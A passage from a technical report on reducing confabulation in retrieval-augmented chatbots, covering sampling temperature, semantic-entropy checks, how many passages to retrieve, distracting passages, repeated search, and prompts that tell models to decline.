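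The count doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares a temperature of zero with the best of three other temperatures. If temperature had no effect, zero would come first about 25% of the time, or in 22 or 23 of the 90 combinations. It came first in 42. On accuracy, zero beat chance by an even wider margin.

But the count doesn't prove that zero is the safest setting either. The 25% figure applies only if each of the four temperatures is equally likely to produce the least fabrication. If fabrication instead rises steadily with temperature in half the models and falls steadily in the other half, the best setting is always either 0 or 1.0, and zero is best about half the time. That is close to the observed 42 out of 90. The 90 results also aren't independent, since many come from the same model at another prompt length or on different hardware. Comparing zero with 1.0 for each model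 would be more informative than counting how often each temperature came first.

A builder who has already chosen a temperature for accuracy would gain little by tuning it again to prevent fabrication. For each model at 32,000 tokens, Roig gives the fabrication rate at the setting with the highest accuracy and the lowest rate at any setting. The median difference between the two is only 0.2 percentage points. The largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, whose rate falls from 53.0% to 49.5%. Hardware may explain part of even these small differences, because the lowest rate could come from a different type of server.

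The direction of the effect can still be clear for an individual model. On one type of server, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate with 128,000 tokens rose from 7.7% at a temperature of zero to 9.8% at 1.0. An office that controls the temperature setting can run this comparison on its own questions, and should include values such as 0.1 and 0.2, which Roig did not test.

### Endless repetition at zero

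A temperature of zero had a clearer drawback with long prompts, where some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit for a reply. Roig counted every reply that hit the limit as a failure of this kind. The count may include a few replies that were merely long, but it differed markedly across temperatures.

| Model | Prompt length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
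| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Of the ten models with the most notable problems, eight failed less often with each increase in temperature. The other two also failed less often at 1.0 than at 0, but their failure rates did not fall at every step.

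Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, explains why. Once a model has repeated a phrase, the repetition can make the same phrase the most likely continuation. At temperature zero, the loop then continues for as long as the phrase ranks first. Random sampling can break it. If the chance of leaving the loop is 10% at each repetition, only about 12% of loops survive 20 repetitions.

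A reply that never ends leaves the user without an answer, even though it isn't a confabulation. A test should count it as a separate type of failure, because a program that looks only for false statements would miss it. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost none of these failures at any temperature, so they are unlikely to be a problem for a chatbot with a short prompt. For longer prompts, Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, might also stop the loops, but Roig did not test it.

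### Repeated answers from the same passages

In a complete chatbot, a reply can change because the search returned different passages, and this can hide the effect of temperature. *Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper from Old Dominion University, describes an experiment that avoided this problem by giving the model the same passages every time it answered a given question. The researchers used nine questions on a machine-learning textbook, three easy, three moderate and three hard. The model answered each question 30 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 1,350 answers.

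The answers were converted to vectors to measure how far apart they were. Higher temperatures spread the answers out. Answers to easy questions stayed fairly close together, while answers to harder questions began to spread at lower temperatures and ended up further apart.

The answers varied but were rarely wrong. A language model acting as judge scored each one from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.9959 for correctness and 0.9981 for groundedness (support from the passages). The lost correctness across all 1,350 answers adds up to about 5.5 points, equivalent to five or six completely wrong answers. Even if every lost point came from the 270 answers at a temperature of 1, average correctness at that temperature would still be about 98%. Lowering the temperature could therefore have prevented very little confabulation on questions like these.

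The questions were probably too easy to reveal more. Nearly perfect scores leave little room for any setting to improve or worsen the result, and a model is likely to know standard textbook material from training. The 1,350 answers also cover only nine questions. A question about a holiday rule that is missing from the collection is a much harder test than a textbook question with a suitable passage. Still, the experiment suggests that when a model has good passages and reads them correctly, a higher temperature changes the wording far more than the facts.

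### What disagreement between answers reveals

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use variation between answers to identify those that are likely to be wrong. They define confabulation more narrowly than usual, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the program's sequence of random draws. If a model invents a date, for example, it may well invent a different one next time.

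Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "up to four weeks" and "no more than 28 days" count as one answer. If P(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum covers all the groups. When every answer means the same thing, the entropy is zero. It rises as the answers spread over more groups. The table shows three possible results for the carer's question when the four-week rule is in the prompt, using the share of answers in each group as its probability.

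| Ten answers at a temperature of 1 | Semantic entropy | Likely answer at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mean four weeks | 0 | Four weeks (right) |
| Four mean 13 weeks, three mean four weeks, three mean 26 weeks | 1.09 | 13 weeks (wrong) |
| Ten mean 13 weeks | 0 | 13 weeks (wrong) |

A single reply at a temperature of zero would conceal the disagreement in the second row. The carer would read "13 weeks", with no sign that most of the probability was on other numbers. Ten samples reveal the disagreement, so the chatbot could decline to answer or pass the question to a member of staff. Sampling doesn't reveal the error in the third row, because the model misreads the passage in the same way each time and its answers all agree. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such systematic errors from their definition of confabulation for this reason.

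Within those limits, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy that ignored meaning did so about 69% of the time. Much of the gain comes from counting differently worded answers as the same when they mean the same thing.

The Old Dominion experiment shows the danger of measuring spread less carefully. Its answers to hard questions were far apart as vectors but nearly all correct, so a chatbot that refused whenever its answers spread out would have refused questions it could answer. The spread also grew with temperature, so a threshold set at one temperature may not suit another.

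Kalai and colleagues' 2026 safeguard relies on the same idea with only two samples.

Both methods need answers that can vary, but the program can still write the reply users see at a low temperature and draw the extra samples at a higher one. This takes several times as much computing for each question and may make users wait longer.

### Why zero does not guarantee identical replies

Developers often set the temperature to zero because they expect the same question to produce the same reply every time. Anthropic warns that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier Claude models.

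Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that handles several users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it has. The differences are normally tiny, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which token ranks first, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

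In Roig's results, Qwen3 235B-A22B at temperature zero fabricated answers to 24.0% of the traps on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip. That 2.4-point gap is as large as many of the differences between temperatures, so a builder who compares two temperatures with one run of each could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the setting.

DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 6.4% on Nvidia servers and 14.4% on AMD servers, both at a temperature of zero and with 32,000 tokens. Roig suspects that the program running the model caused the difference, rather than the chips, because the Nvidia servers had a version about two months newer. If so, an ordinary software update could change the fabrication rate more than most temperature changes do, and an office would need to repeat its tests after each update. An office that must give every user the same reply to a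 common question would do better to store an approved reply than to rely on a temperature of zero.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Builders can't change the temperature on many current commercial models. Anthropic removed the setting with Claude Opus 4.7. On that model and later ones, including Claude Opus 5, a request that sets any temperature other than the default returns an error. The same applies to top-k sampling and to top-p, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability.

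The same policy applies to newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists these sampling settings among those that return an error. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* advise developers to leave them out. These settings are one reason programs written for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 can stop working on Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

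Some older Claude models still accept a temperature setting. Anthropic lets developers set temperature or top-p on Claude Haiku 4.5, but not both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also appears to accept a temperature setting, since a release note from November 2026 describes how a non-default temperature can affect the hidden watermark in that model's text.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead ignore the temperature setting without returning an error, so an office could set it to zero, see normal replies and wrongly conclude that the setting was working. Google has announced that later generations of Gemini will return an error, which would be better for the office because it could see the problem.

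OpenAI restricts the setting as well. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. In *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, a user posted the error the model returns for a temperature of 0.2. Another participant argued that GPT-5 being a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it replies, did not justify removing the control. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI lets developers set the temperature only if they switch reasoning off. An office using one of these models might therefore have to choose between controlling the temperature and letting the model reason about the passages.

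Both Anthropic and Google recommend written instructions in place of the old settings. Google advises developers who want more consistent replies to give the model explicit rules for their use case. Such rules can set a fixed format or specify when the model should decline, but they don't rescale token probabilities through the softmax formula as temperature does. Answers still vary at these models' default temperature of 1, so developers can sample repeatedly and look for disagreement between answers, even though they can't suppress it.

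Developers who run open-weight models on their own servers still control the temperature directly, as Roig did. A low but non-zero value is a reasonable starting point for factual questions with short prompts. Developers should expect it to remove occasional stray words, and should compare models before spending much time on small temperature adjustments.

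## Does retrieving fewer passages reduce confabulation?

Giving the model fewer passages can reduce wrong answers, but it also reduces right ones, because the prompt is more likely to lack the passage with the answer. Experiments mostly find that retrieving more than about ten passages adds few right answers. Retrieving fewer passages also often fails to remove the ones most likely to mislead a model, because they tend to rank near the top.

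### What each extra passage adds

Recall at k is the share of answerable questions for which the search ranks a passage containing the answer in the top k. Raising k can't lower recall, because it only adds passages to those already in the prompt.

Most of the added passages are irrelevant, though. A collection usually has only a few passages that answer a given question, so a longer list contains a larger proportion of passages that don't, as *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) points out. If only one passage has the answer, it makes up a third of the list at k = 3 and a thirtieth at k = 30. Many of the others cover the same subject without answering the question, and the model may take its answer from one of them even when the right passage is also in the prompt.

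An invented example shows how these two effects combine. Every question is answerable, and the office has measured three rates: how often the retrieved passages contain the answer (recall), how often the model answers correctly when the answer is in the prompt, and how often it declines when the answer isn't. For simplicity, the model never declines when the answer is in the prompt.

| | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
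|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the prompt (recall) | 70% | 88% | 94% |
| Model answers correctly when it is there | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| Model declines when it is not there | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| **Right answers, of all questions** | 66.5% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| **Wrong answers, of all questions** | 6.5% | 10.0% | 17.4% |
| **Refusals, of all questions** | 27.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Error rate among answers | 8.9% | 11.0% | 18.1% |

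At k = 10, the model answers 81.0% of questions correctly (0.88 × 0.92) and 10.0% incorrectly. For 7.0% of all questions, the prompt contains the answer but the model misuses it (0.88 × 0.08). For another 3.0%, the prompt lacks the answer but the model answers anyway (0.12 × 0.25).

Retrieving 30 passages instead of 10 produces fewer right answers and raises wrong answers from 10.0% to 17.4%. The only improvement is that refusals fall from 9.0% to 3.6%, so k = 30 would make sense only for an office that considers a refusal worse than a wrong answer. The extra errors come from questions whose answer was in the prompt. Wrong answers to those questions rise from 7.0% to 15.0% of all responses.

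The choice between k = 3 and k = 10 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of every 100 questions, k = 3 avoids about 3.5 wrong answers and loses about 14.5 right ones. It is better only if a wrong answer does more than about 4.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a fifth of the questions were unanswerable, the model would answer 10% of those at k = 3 and 25% at k = 10, and this threshold would fall to about 2. A small k is therefore more attractive when the collection has many gaps.

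An office can measure recall without running the language model at all. It needs a set of real questions and a note of which passage answers each one. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, did this with 1,039 questions that members of the public had sent to South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance. For each question, they checked whether the search had found any of the legal provisions that the ministry's expert cited in reply. Their best search method found at least one for 38% of the questions at k = 50, 44% at k = 100 and 48% at k = 200. (Kim and Lee call this figure the hit rate, and use "recall" for the share of all the cited provisions that the search finds.)

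Quadrupling the number of passages added only ten percentage points to recall, and for more than half the questions the search still found no relevant provision. Kim and Lee attribute this to people describing their problems in everyday words while the law uses technical terms. A benefits office may well face the same difficulty. Where recall levels off this early, improving the search will help more than raising k.

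### How much harm a near miss does

Some irrelevant passages do almost no harm. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure the potential harm by giving a model one irrelevant passage on its own, with an instruction to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. If q is the question and p the passage, then

distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines, given q and p)

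If a model given only the 13-week passage declined the carer's question 15% of the time, the passage's distracting effect would be 0.85. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage hard if its score is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. Few of the passages they scored fell in between.

They then put one distracting passage in the prompt beside the right one. The questions were ones people had typed into Google, and the passages came from Wikipedia. For five of their seven models, the table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with the right passage alone, and how many percentage points that fell when a distracting passage was added.

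| Model | Right passage only | Points lost with a weak distracting passage | Points lost with a hard distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard passage lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points across all seven models. The drop was smallest, at about 6 points, for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Amiraz and colleagues counted a reply as right if it contained the reference answer, so some of the drop may come from refusals rather than wrong answers. They also included some distracting passages that a language model had written to mislead, which may lower accuracy more than those in an ordinary collection.

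Ordinary searches still return many hard distracting passages. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, searched Wikipedia for answers to three sets of factual questions. When they used vector search, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distracting passage in the top ten results. These passages tended to rank high, while low-ranked passages had almost no distracting effect.

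This limits what a builder can achieve by lowering k, because that removes the lowest-ranked passages first, and those do the least damage. A high-ranking near miss like the 13-week rule would still be retrieved.

The same passages also tend to mislead different models. Amiraz and colleagues found that the scores from different models were strongly correlated. An office could therefore use a small, cheap model to look for the worst near misses in its own collection, then rewrite them. For instance, it could add a note to the 13-week page that the rule doesn't apply to Carer's Allowance.

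Developers can also train a model to resist distracting passages. When Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on hard passages, its accuracy on the Google questions rose from 40.3% to 49.4%. Most of the gain came from prompts with no relevant passage, where accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% because the model ignored the distracting passages and answered from parametric memory. A benefits office would have to count those answers as confabulations even when they were correct. On prompts that did contain a relevant passage, accuracy rose only from 56.7% to 59.8%, compared with 62.4% when the model was trained on ordinary search results instead.

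### Experiments that vary the number of passages

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models that accept long prompts benefit from many passages. Four models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, received increasing numbers of passages from two search methods: E5, which compares vectors, and BM25, which compares words. E5 was much better at search, with a recall of 90% at 40 passages against 73% for BM25.

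As the number of retrieved passages grew, every model's accuracy with E5 rose at first and then either levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell slightly. Retrieving many passages therefore did more harm with E5, the better search method. To find out why, Jin and colleagues gave three models one passage with the answer and a growing number of irrelevant ones. Irrelevant passages from E5 reduced accuracy more than those from BM25 or passages picked at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with irrelevant ones that resembled relevant ones, so for that model at least, the length of the prompt can't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

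Later experiments put the turning point at about ten passages. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), accuracy stopped improving at ten passages (k = 10). With more passages, it fell significantly on two sets of questions requiring step-by-step reasoning, one in science and one in mathematics. Much of that fall came from blank replies rather than confabulation. Cuconasu and colleagues found that retrieval recall also levelled off early, especially with a reranker, and concluded that going beyond ten passages mostly adds irrelevant text.

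*A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) describes one of the few experiments that measured faithfulness directly. Its developers kept the search, the prompt and a small local model fixed and varied only k, the number of passages retrieved. On answerable questions, faithfulness was fairly stable at low values of k and declined after 10. The relevance score, which measures how closely the answer resembles the question, hardly changed. A plausible but unsupported answer can still score well on relevance, so an office that tracked only that score would have missed the decline in faithfulness.

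Accuracy can also look almost flat on a chart while wrong answers increase. In the invented example, accuracy is 81.0% at k = 10 and 79.0% at k = 30, but wrong answers rise from 10.0% to 17.4%. The same could be true of several of the published curves that level off.

Some evidence suggests that newer models still have this weakness, but it is incomplete. Near misses reduced the accuracy of every model that Amiraz and colleagues tested in 2025, and faithfulness declined with a small model in the 2026 advising system. Neither study tested models close to the strongest of late 2026, which may well tolerate more passages, and Roig's prompts were too long to settle the question. It would be reasonable to start by testing a factual chatbot with k at 3, 5, 10 and 20 on the office's own questions, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

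### Does the order of the passages matter?

When a prompt contains many passages, a language model may overlook information in the middle and make better use of the beginning and end. A graph of accuracy against the position of the relevant information is then U-shaped. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave this tendency its name.

Jin and colleagues tried to exploit this by putting the highest-ranked passages at both ends. With five passages, the order by rank becomes 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Reordering made almost no difference with few passages but consistently raised accuracy with many. In the 2025 experiment with reasoning questions, the same method had no benefit at k = 100.

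The shape of the curve also varies. *HELMET* (2024) placed the relevant fact at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with it in the middle than at the beginning. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) again found a U-shaped curve, for text, images and a mixture of the two. On the image task, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 11% higher with the evidence at the end than in the middle.

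With five or ten passages from a real search, the position of the relevant passage seems to matter very little. Cuconasu and colleagues placed one relevant passage among four weakly distracting ones and moved it through all five positions. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 79.0% of questions correctly with the relevant passage in the worst position and 82.7% with it in the best. Replacing one of the weak distractors with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, more than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst positions.

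Cuconasu and colleagues then took the top five passages from actual searches and arranged them in five ways, including at random. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no arrangement was significantly better than random order for any of the four models. They explain that relevant passages and hard distracting ones both rank high, so putting high-ranked passages in the best positions helps both. A builder who retrieves only a few passages can leave their order alone and work on which ones reach the prompt.

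### Reranking and cut-offs

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing precomputed vectors, so the first search usually picks a few dozen or a few hundred candidates for the reranker to sort. The builder can then use a smaller k without losing as much recall. In the Korean study, the best combination of search and reranker raised the share of cited provisions in the top 20 from 17% to 29%. The same search found only 32% in its top 200, so the reranker had put nearly all the cited provisions that the search found into the top 20.

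Because every prompt in that study contained 20 passages, Kim and Lee could also compare questions whose relevant provisions ranked high with questions whose provisions ranked low. Better ranking was associated with significantly fewer wrong answers in all six configurations that used GPT-4o, but in only two of the six that used EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model.

Kim and Lee also argue that finding more of the relevant law can make answers worse, but their evidence is weak. Higher recall at 200 was associated with significantly fewer correct answers in only two of the 12 configurations. The model also never received 200 passages, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of raising k.

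Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top positions more distracting on average. An irrelevant passage selected by both retrieval and reranking is likely to closely resemble an answer, as the 13-week rule does.

Mala, Gezici and Giannotti show in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that better retrieval can increase both right and wrong answers. They compared a basic vector search with a stronger system that combined two searches and a reranker. They instructed the models to decline to answer if the passages were insufficient. The table shows the results for two models on 1,200 questions that each required facts from two passages. The error rates are calculated from the published figures.

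| Model | Retrieval | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | Basic | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Stronger | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stronger | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% | 26.5% |

Both models declined to answer much less often with the stronger retrieval. For Llama, the extra answers were about as reliable as the rest. For Qwen, they were less reliable, perhaps because the stronger search often found only one of the two necessary passages. A third model, Gemma 2 2B, declined 99% of questions with basic retrieval. With stronger retrieval, it answered 9% correctly and 31% incorrectly. These are small models, and larger ones may handle incomplete evidence better. Still, a builder who improves the search should test refusals again, because a model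 that often declined may have done so only because it received poor passages.

Instead of a fixed k, a program can use a relevance cut-off, which keeps only passages that score above a threshold. An easy question might get one passage and a broad one eight, and if no passage reaches the threshold, the program can decline to answer without calling the model. A cut-off should work well on questions unrelated to the collection.

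A score threshold is much less suited to near misses, because the score measures similarity and a hard distracting passage is very similar to the question. If the wrong 13-week passage scores 0.82 and the right four-week passage scores 0.77, any threshold that removes the wrong one also removes the right one. A threshold set too high would also leave some answerable questions without passages and cause over-refusals, much like those of CustomGPT.ai's product. The threshold depends on the embedding model or reranker that produces the scores, so a builder who replaces either has to choose it again.

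Varying k, the number of passages given to the model, is a compromise between always retrieving few and always retrieving many. The program might pass on three passages when the scores fall steeply after the third, and ten when they decline slowly. Few studies directly compare such methods with a fixed k. The findings on distracting passages suggest that the gains would be modest, because these methods mainly remove low-scoring passages, which are the least harmful. They may still be worthwhile for reducing computation, or for raising k only on questions that need several passages.

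### Systems that search repeatedly

In many newer systems, the model writes its own search queries, reads the results and can search again before it answers. Retrieval depth then sets the number of passages per search, and the total in the prompt also depends on how many searches the model makes. Repeated searching can find facts that a single search would miss, but it also gives the model more chances to retrieve passages that seem relevant and don't answer the question.

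Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether searching makes models less likely to decline to answer. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the unknown future, had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the capital of Georgia without specifying the country or the US state. Declining included asking for clarification or giving partial information without committing to an answer.

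OpenAI's o4-mini declined 52.3% of the unanswerable questions when it could not search and 46.3% when it could search up to 19 times. Most of the gain on answerable questions came with the first search, and accuracy peaked at a limit of about seven searches. The combined share of right answers and proper refusals was highest, at about 61%, with a limit of three. It was slightly lower with a limit of 19, and each correct response took much more computing.

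Giving nine models access to search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they refused to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose refusal rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi K2, refused slightly more often with search. For most models, search therefore greatly increased correct answers while only slightly reducing refusals.

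The content of the retrieved documents made a bigger difference than whether the model searched. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. o4-mini declined 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when it retrieved only documents of the first kind, and 89.4% when it retrieved only documents of the second. These groups contained different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how obvious the problem was in each question. Documents indicating that something is unknown or doesn't apply made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions.

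Adding more documents that indicate a question has no answer helped a little. When Xie and colleagues put ten artificial ones into the collection for each question, the average refusal rate of six models on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 53.8%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only half a point. They suggest that the gain was small because the search often ranked the new documents too low, or because the many other documents outweighed them. A benefits office could write such pages itself, for example to state which common questions its guidance doesn't cover and whom to ask instead.

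GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. After a series of unanswerable questions, its refusal rate stayed stable or rose slightly. A test that asks every question in a new conversation would miss this effect.

Most of these questions have no answer anywhere, whereas the carer's question has an answer that is missing from the collection. Repeated failed searches could be useful evidence that the answer isn't there, if the model can detect that they failed. Failure is hard to detect with a vector search because it always returns the nearest passages, however poor the match.

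Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, tested a search that fails more visibly. In LogicalRAG, their system, the model writes queries with exact phrases and the operators AND, OR and NOT, and the search returns only passages that match. A query for both "Carer's Allowance" and "holiday" might return nothing from the benefits office's collection. The model can then try "abroad" or "travel", and if those fail too, it has good reason to decline to answer. The comparison system used the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and the same procedure of up to eight searches, but combined keyword and vector search.

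The researchers took 400 questions from each of three sets and removed the passages that supported the answers. The table gives the averages.

| Result with the evidence removed | Keyword and vector search | LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Wrong, unsupported answer | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Correct answer despite the missing evidence | 10.5% | 9.0% |

LogicalRAG declined more often and gave fewer wrong answers on all three sets. Across the 1,200 questions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The correct answers should also concern an office, since many probably came from the model's parametric memory rather than the retrieved passages. If all the correct answers count as unsupported, LogicalRAG reduced the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 23.3% to 17.3%.

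Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clearer signal from failed searches. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. LogicalRAG may also have put fewer near misses in the prompt. Fewer searches can't explain the improvement, because LogicalRAG made slightly more searches per question than the comparison system in the main experiments (3.77 against 3.55).

The loss of correct answers depended on the collection. With all the passages in place and a very large Wikipedia collection, the two systems were equally accurate, at about 72%. With collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages, closer to what a single office might have, LogicalRAG scored 78.4% and the comparison system 80.7%. Nearly all of that gap came from the hardest set of questions. Exact searches also depend on the model's ability to guess the documents' wording. With a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, LogicalRAG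 was about three points less accurate than the comparison system on the large collection.

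## Do instructions to decline work?

An instruction to decline usually works when the passages plainly lack the answer, although it makes models decline some questions that the passages do answer. It helps much less when a passage contains a wrong answer, because the model only has to check whether an answer is there, not whether it is correct. The same instruction can affect two models very differently.

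### What each wording asks

Builders commonly use three instructions, often together. The carer's question about holidays abroad shows how a model could follow each one and still go wrong.

| Instruction | What the model has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Use only the context" | Take facts from the passages and not from memory | The model applies the 13-week rule to Carer's Allowance, since nothing tells it what to do about a gap |
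| "Say you don't know if the context doesn't contain the answer" | Notice the gap and decline | The model mistakes the 13-week rule for the answer |
| "First judge whether the context suffices" | Assess the passages, then answer or decline | The assessment contains the same mistake |

Small differences in wording can matter too. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested an instruction to refuse "if you do not have sufficient knowledge to answer the question". A model that learned the four-week holiday rule in training could follow this instruction and still give the carer an answer that no passage supports. Another of their prompts avoids this by restricting the model to information from the passages.

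Asking for a judgement first may make a refusal more likely, because the model will already have written that the passages cover other benefits but not Carer's Allowance. This can only work if the model writes the judgement before it decides whether to answer.

### The same questions with four kinds of evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested instructions to decline on the same questions with different passages. Half of the 1,000 questions had been typed into Google by users, and half came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two passages. Every prompt contained five passages.

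| Evidence | Passages in the prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Only passages with the answer, repeated to fill the five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Three places with the answer, two near misses | Answer |
| Missing | Five near misses | Decline |
| Misleading | One passage with the answer changed to a wrong one, four near misses | Decline |

The near misses came from actual searches. A program made the misleading passages by replacing the right answer with something of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. The program could make a suitable change for 532 of the questions.

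Setiawan tested three small open-weight models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, under five policies. The baseline prompt told the model to use only the context. A second prompt added an explicit rule to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and a third asked the model to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient. The last two policies kept the explicit rule and added a check against the model's own memory. The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

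| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only, no rule | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Explicit rule | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Step-by-step judgement | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Explicit rule and conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| Explicit rule and contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 41.3% |

With the explicit rule, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing. They rarely did so without the rule either, apart from Phi, which answered 26.7% of the Google questions. The reply format probably helped, because every prompt, including the baseline, required the model to begin by choosing "answer" or "abstain". A chatbot that writes ordinary text doesn't have to make this choice, so it may answer without evidence more often.

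Given a single misleading passage, the models answered 63% of the Google questions and 20% of the HotpotQA questions despite the explicit rule. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in HotpotQA often breaks the link between the two facts needed to answer a question, and the model may detect the inconsistency. An edited passage that reads smoothly and answers the question by itself contains no such inconsistency.

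The rule also lowered the share of questions answered with supportive evidence by 12.4 percentage points. Most of the drop came from Phi, whose share fell by 28 points, compared with 6.5 for Llama and 3 for Qwen. Under the rule, the models declined 378 questions that they had answered without it, and 173 of those answers (45.8%) had matched the reference answer exactly. Another 134 weren't exact matches but shared at least one word with the reference answer, so the real loss may be larger. Without the rule, 56.9% of all answers given with supportive evidence were exact matches, so the answers that the rule removed were only somewhat worse than average. This isn't surprising, since the evidence had no gap for the models to detect.

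### Why a wrong passage passes the test

A refusal rule tests whether evidence is present, not whether it is right. The passage naming Anne Archer contains enough information to answer the question, so it would count as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that replies "Anne Archer" has followed the rule, and so has one that answers "£196" from the benefits office's outdated page.

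Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading prompt as a failure, but most of these answers weren't confabulations. With the explicit rule, 63% of them repeated the planted answer, which the passage supports. Only 3% were correct, presumably from memory. The remaining third matched neither the planted answer nor the correct one and are closer to confabulation, although some may be shortened versions of the planted name that the matching program missed.

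A stricter refusal rule is therefore the wrong way to prevent errors that come from outdated pages. The office would do better to remove old pages, or to include in every passage the date each rule took effect so that the model can compare dates.

### Checking the passages against the model's memory

The conflict check runs each question through the model twice, once with the passages and once without. If the model gives two high-confidence answers that differ, the program declines to answer. If the model gives no high-confidence answer without the passages, the program keeps the answer based on them.

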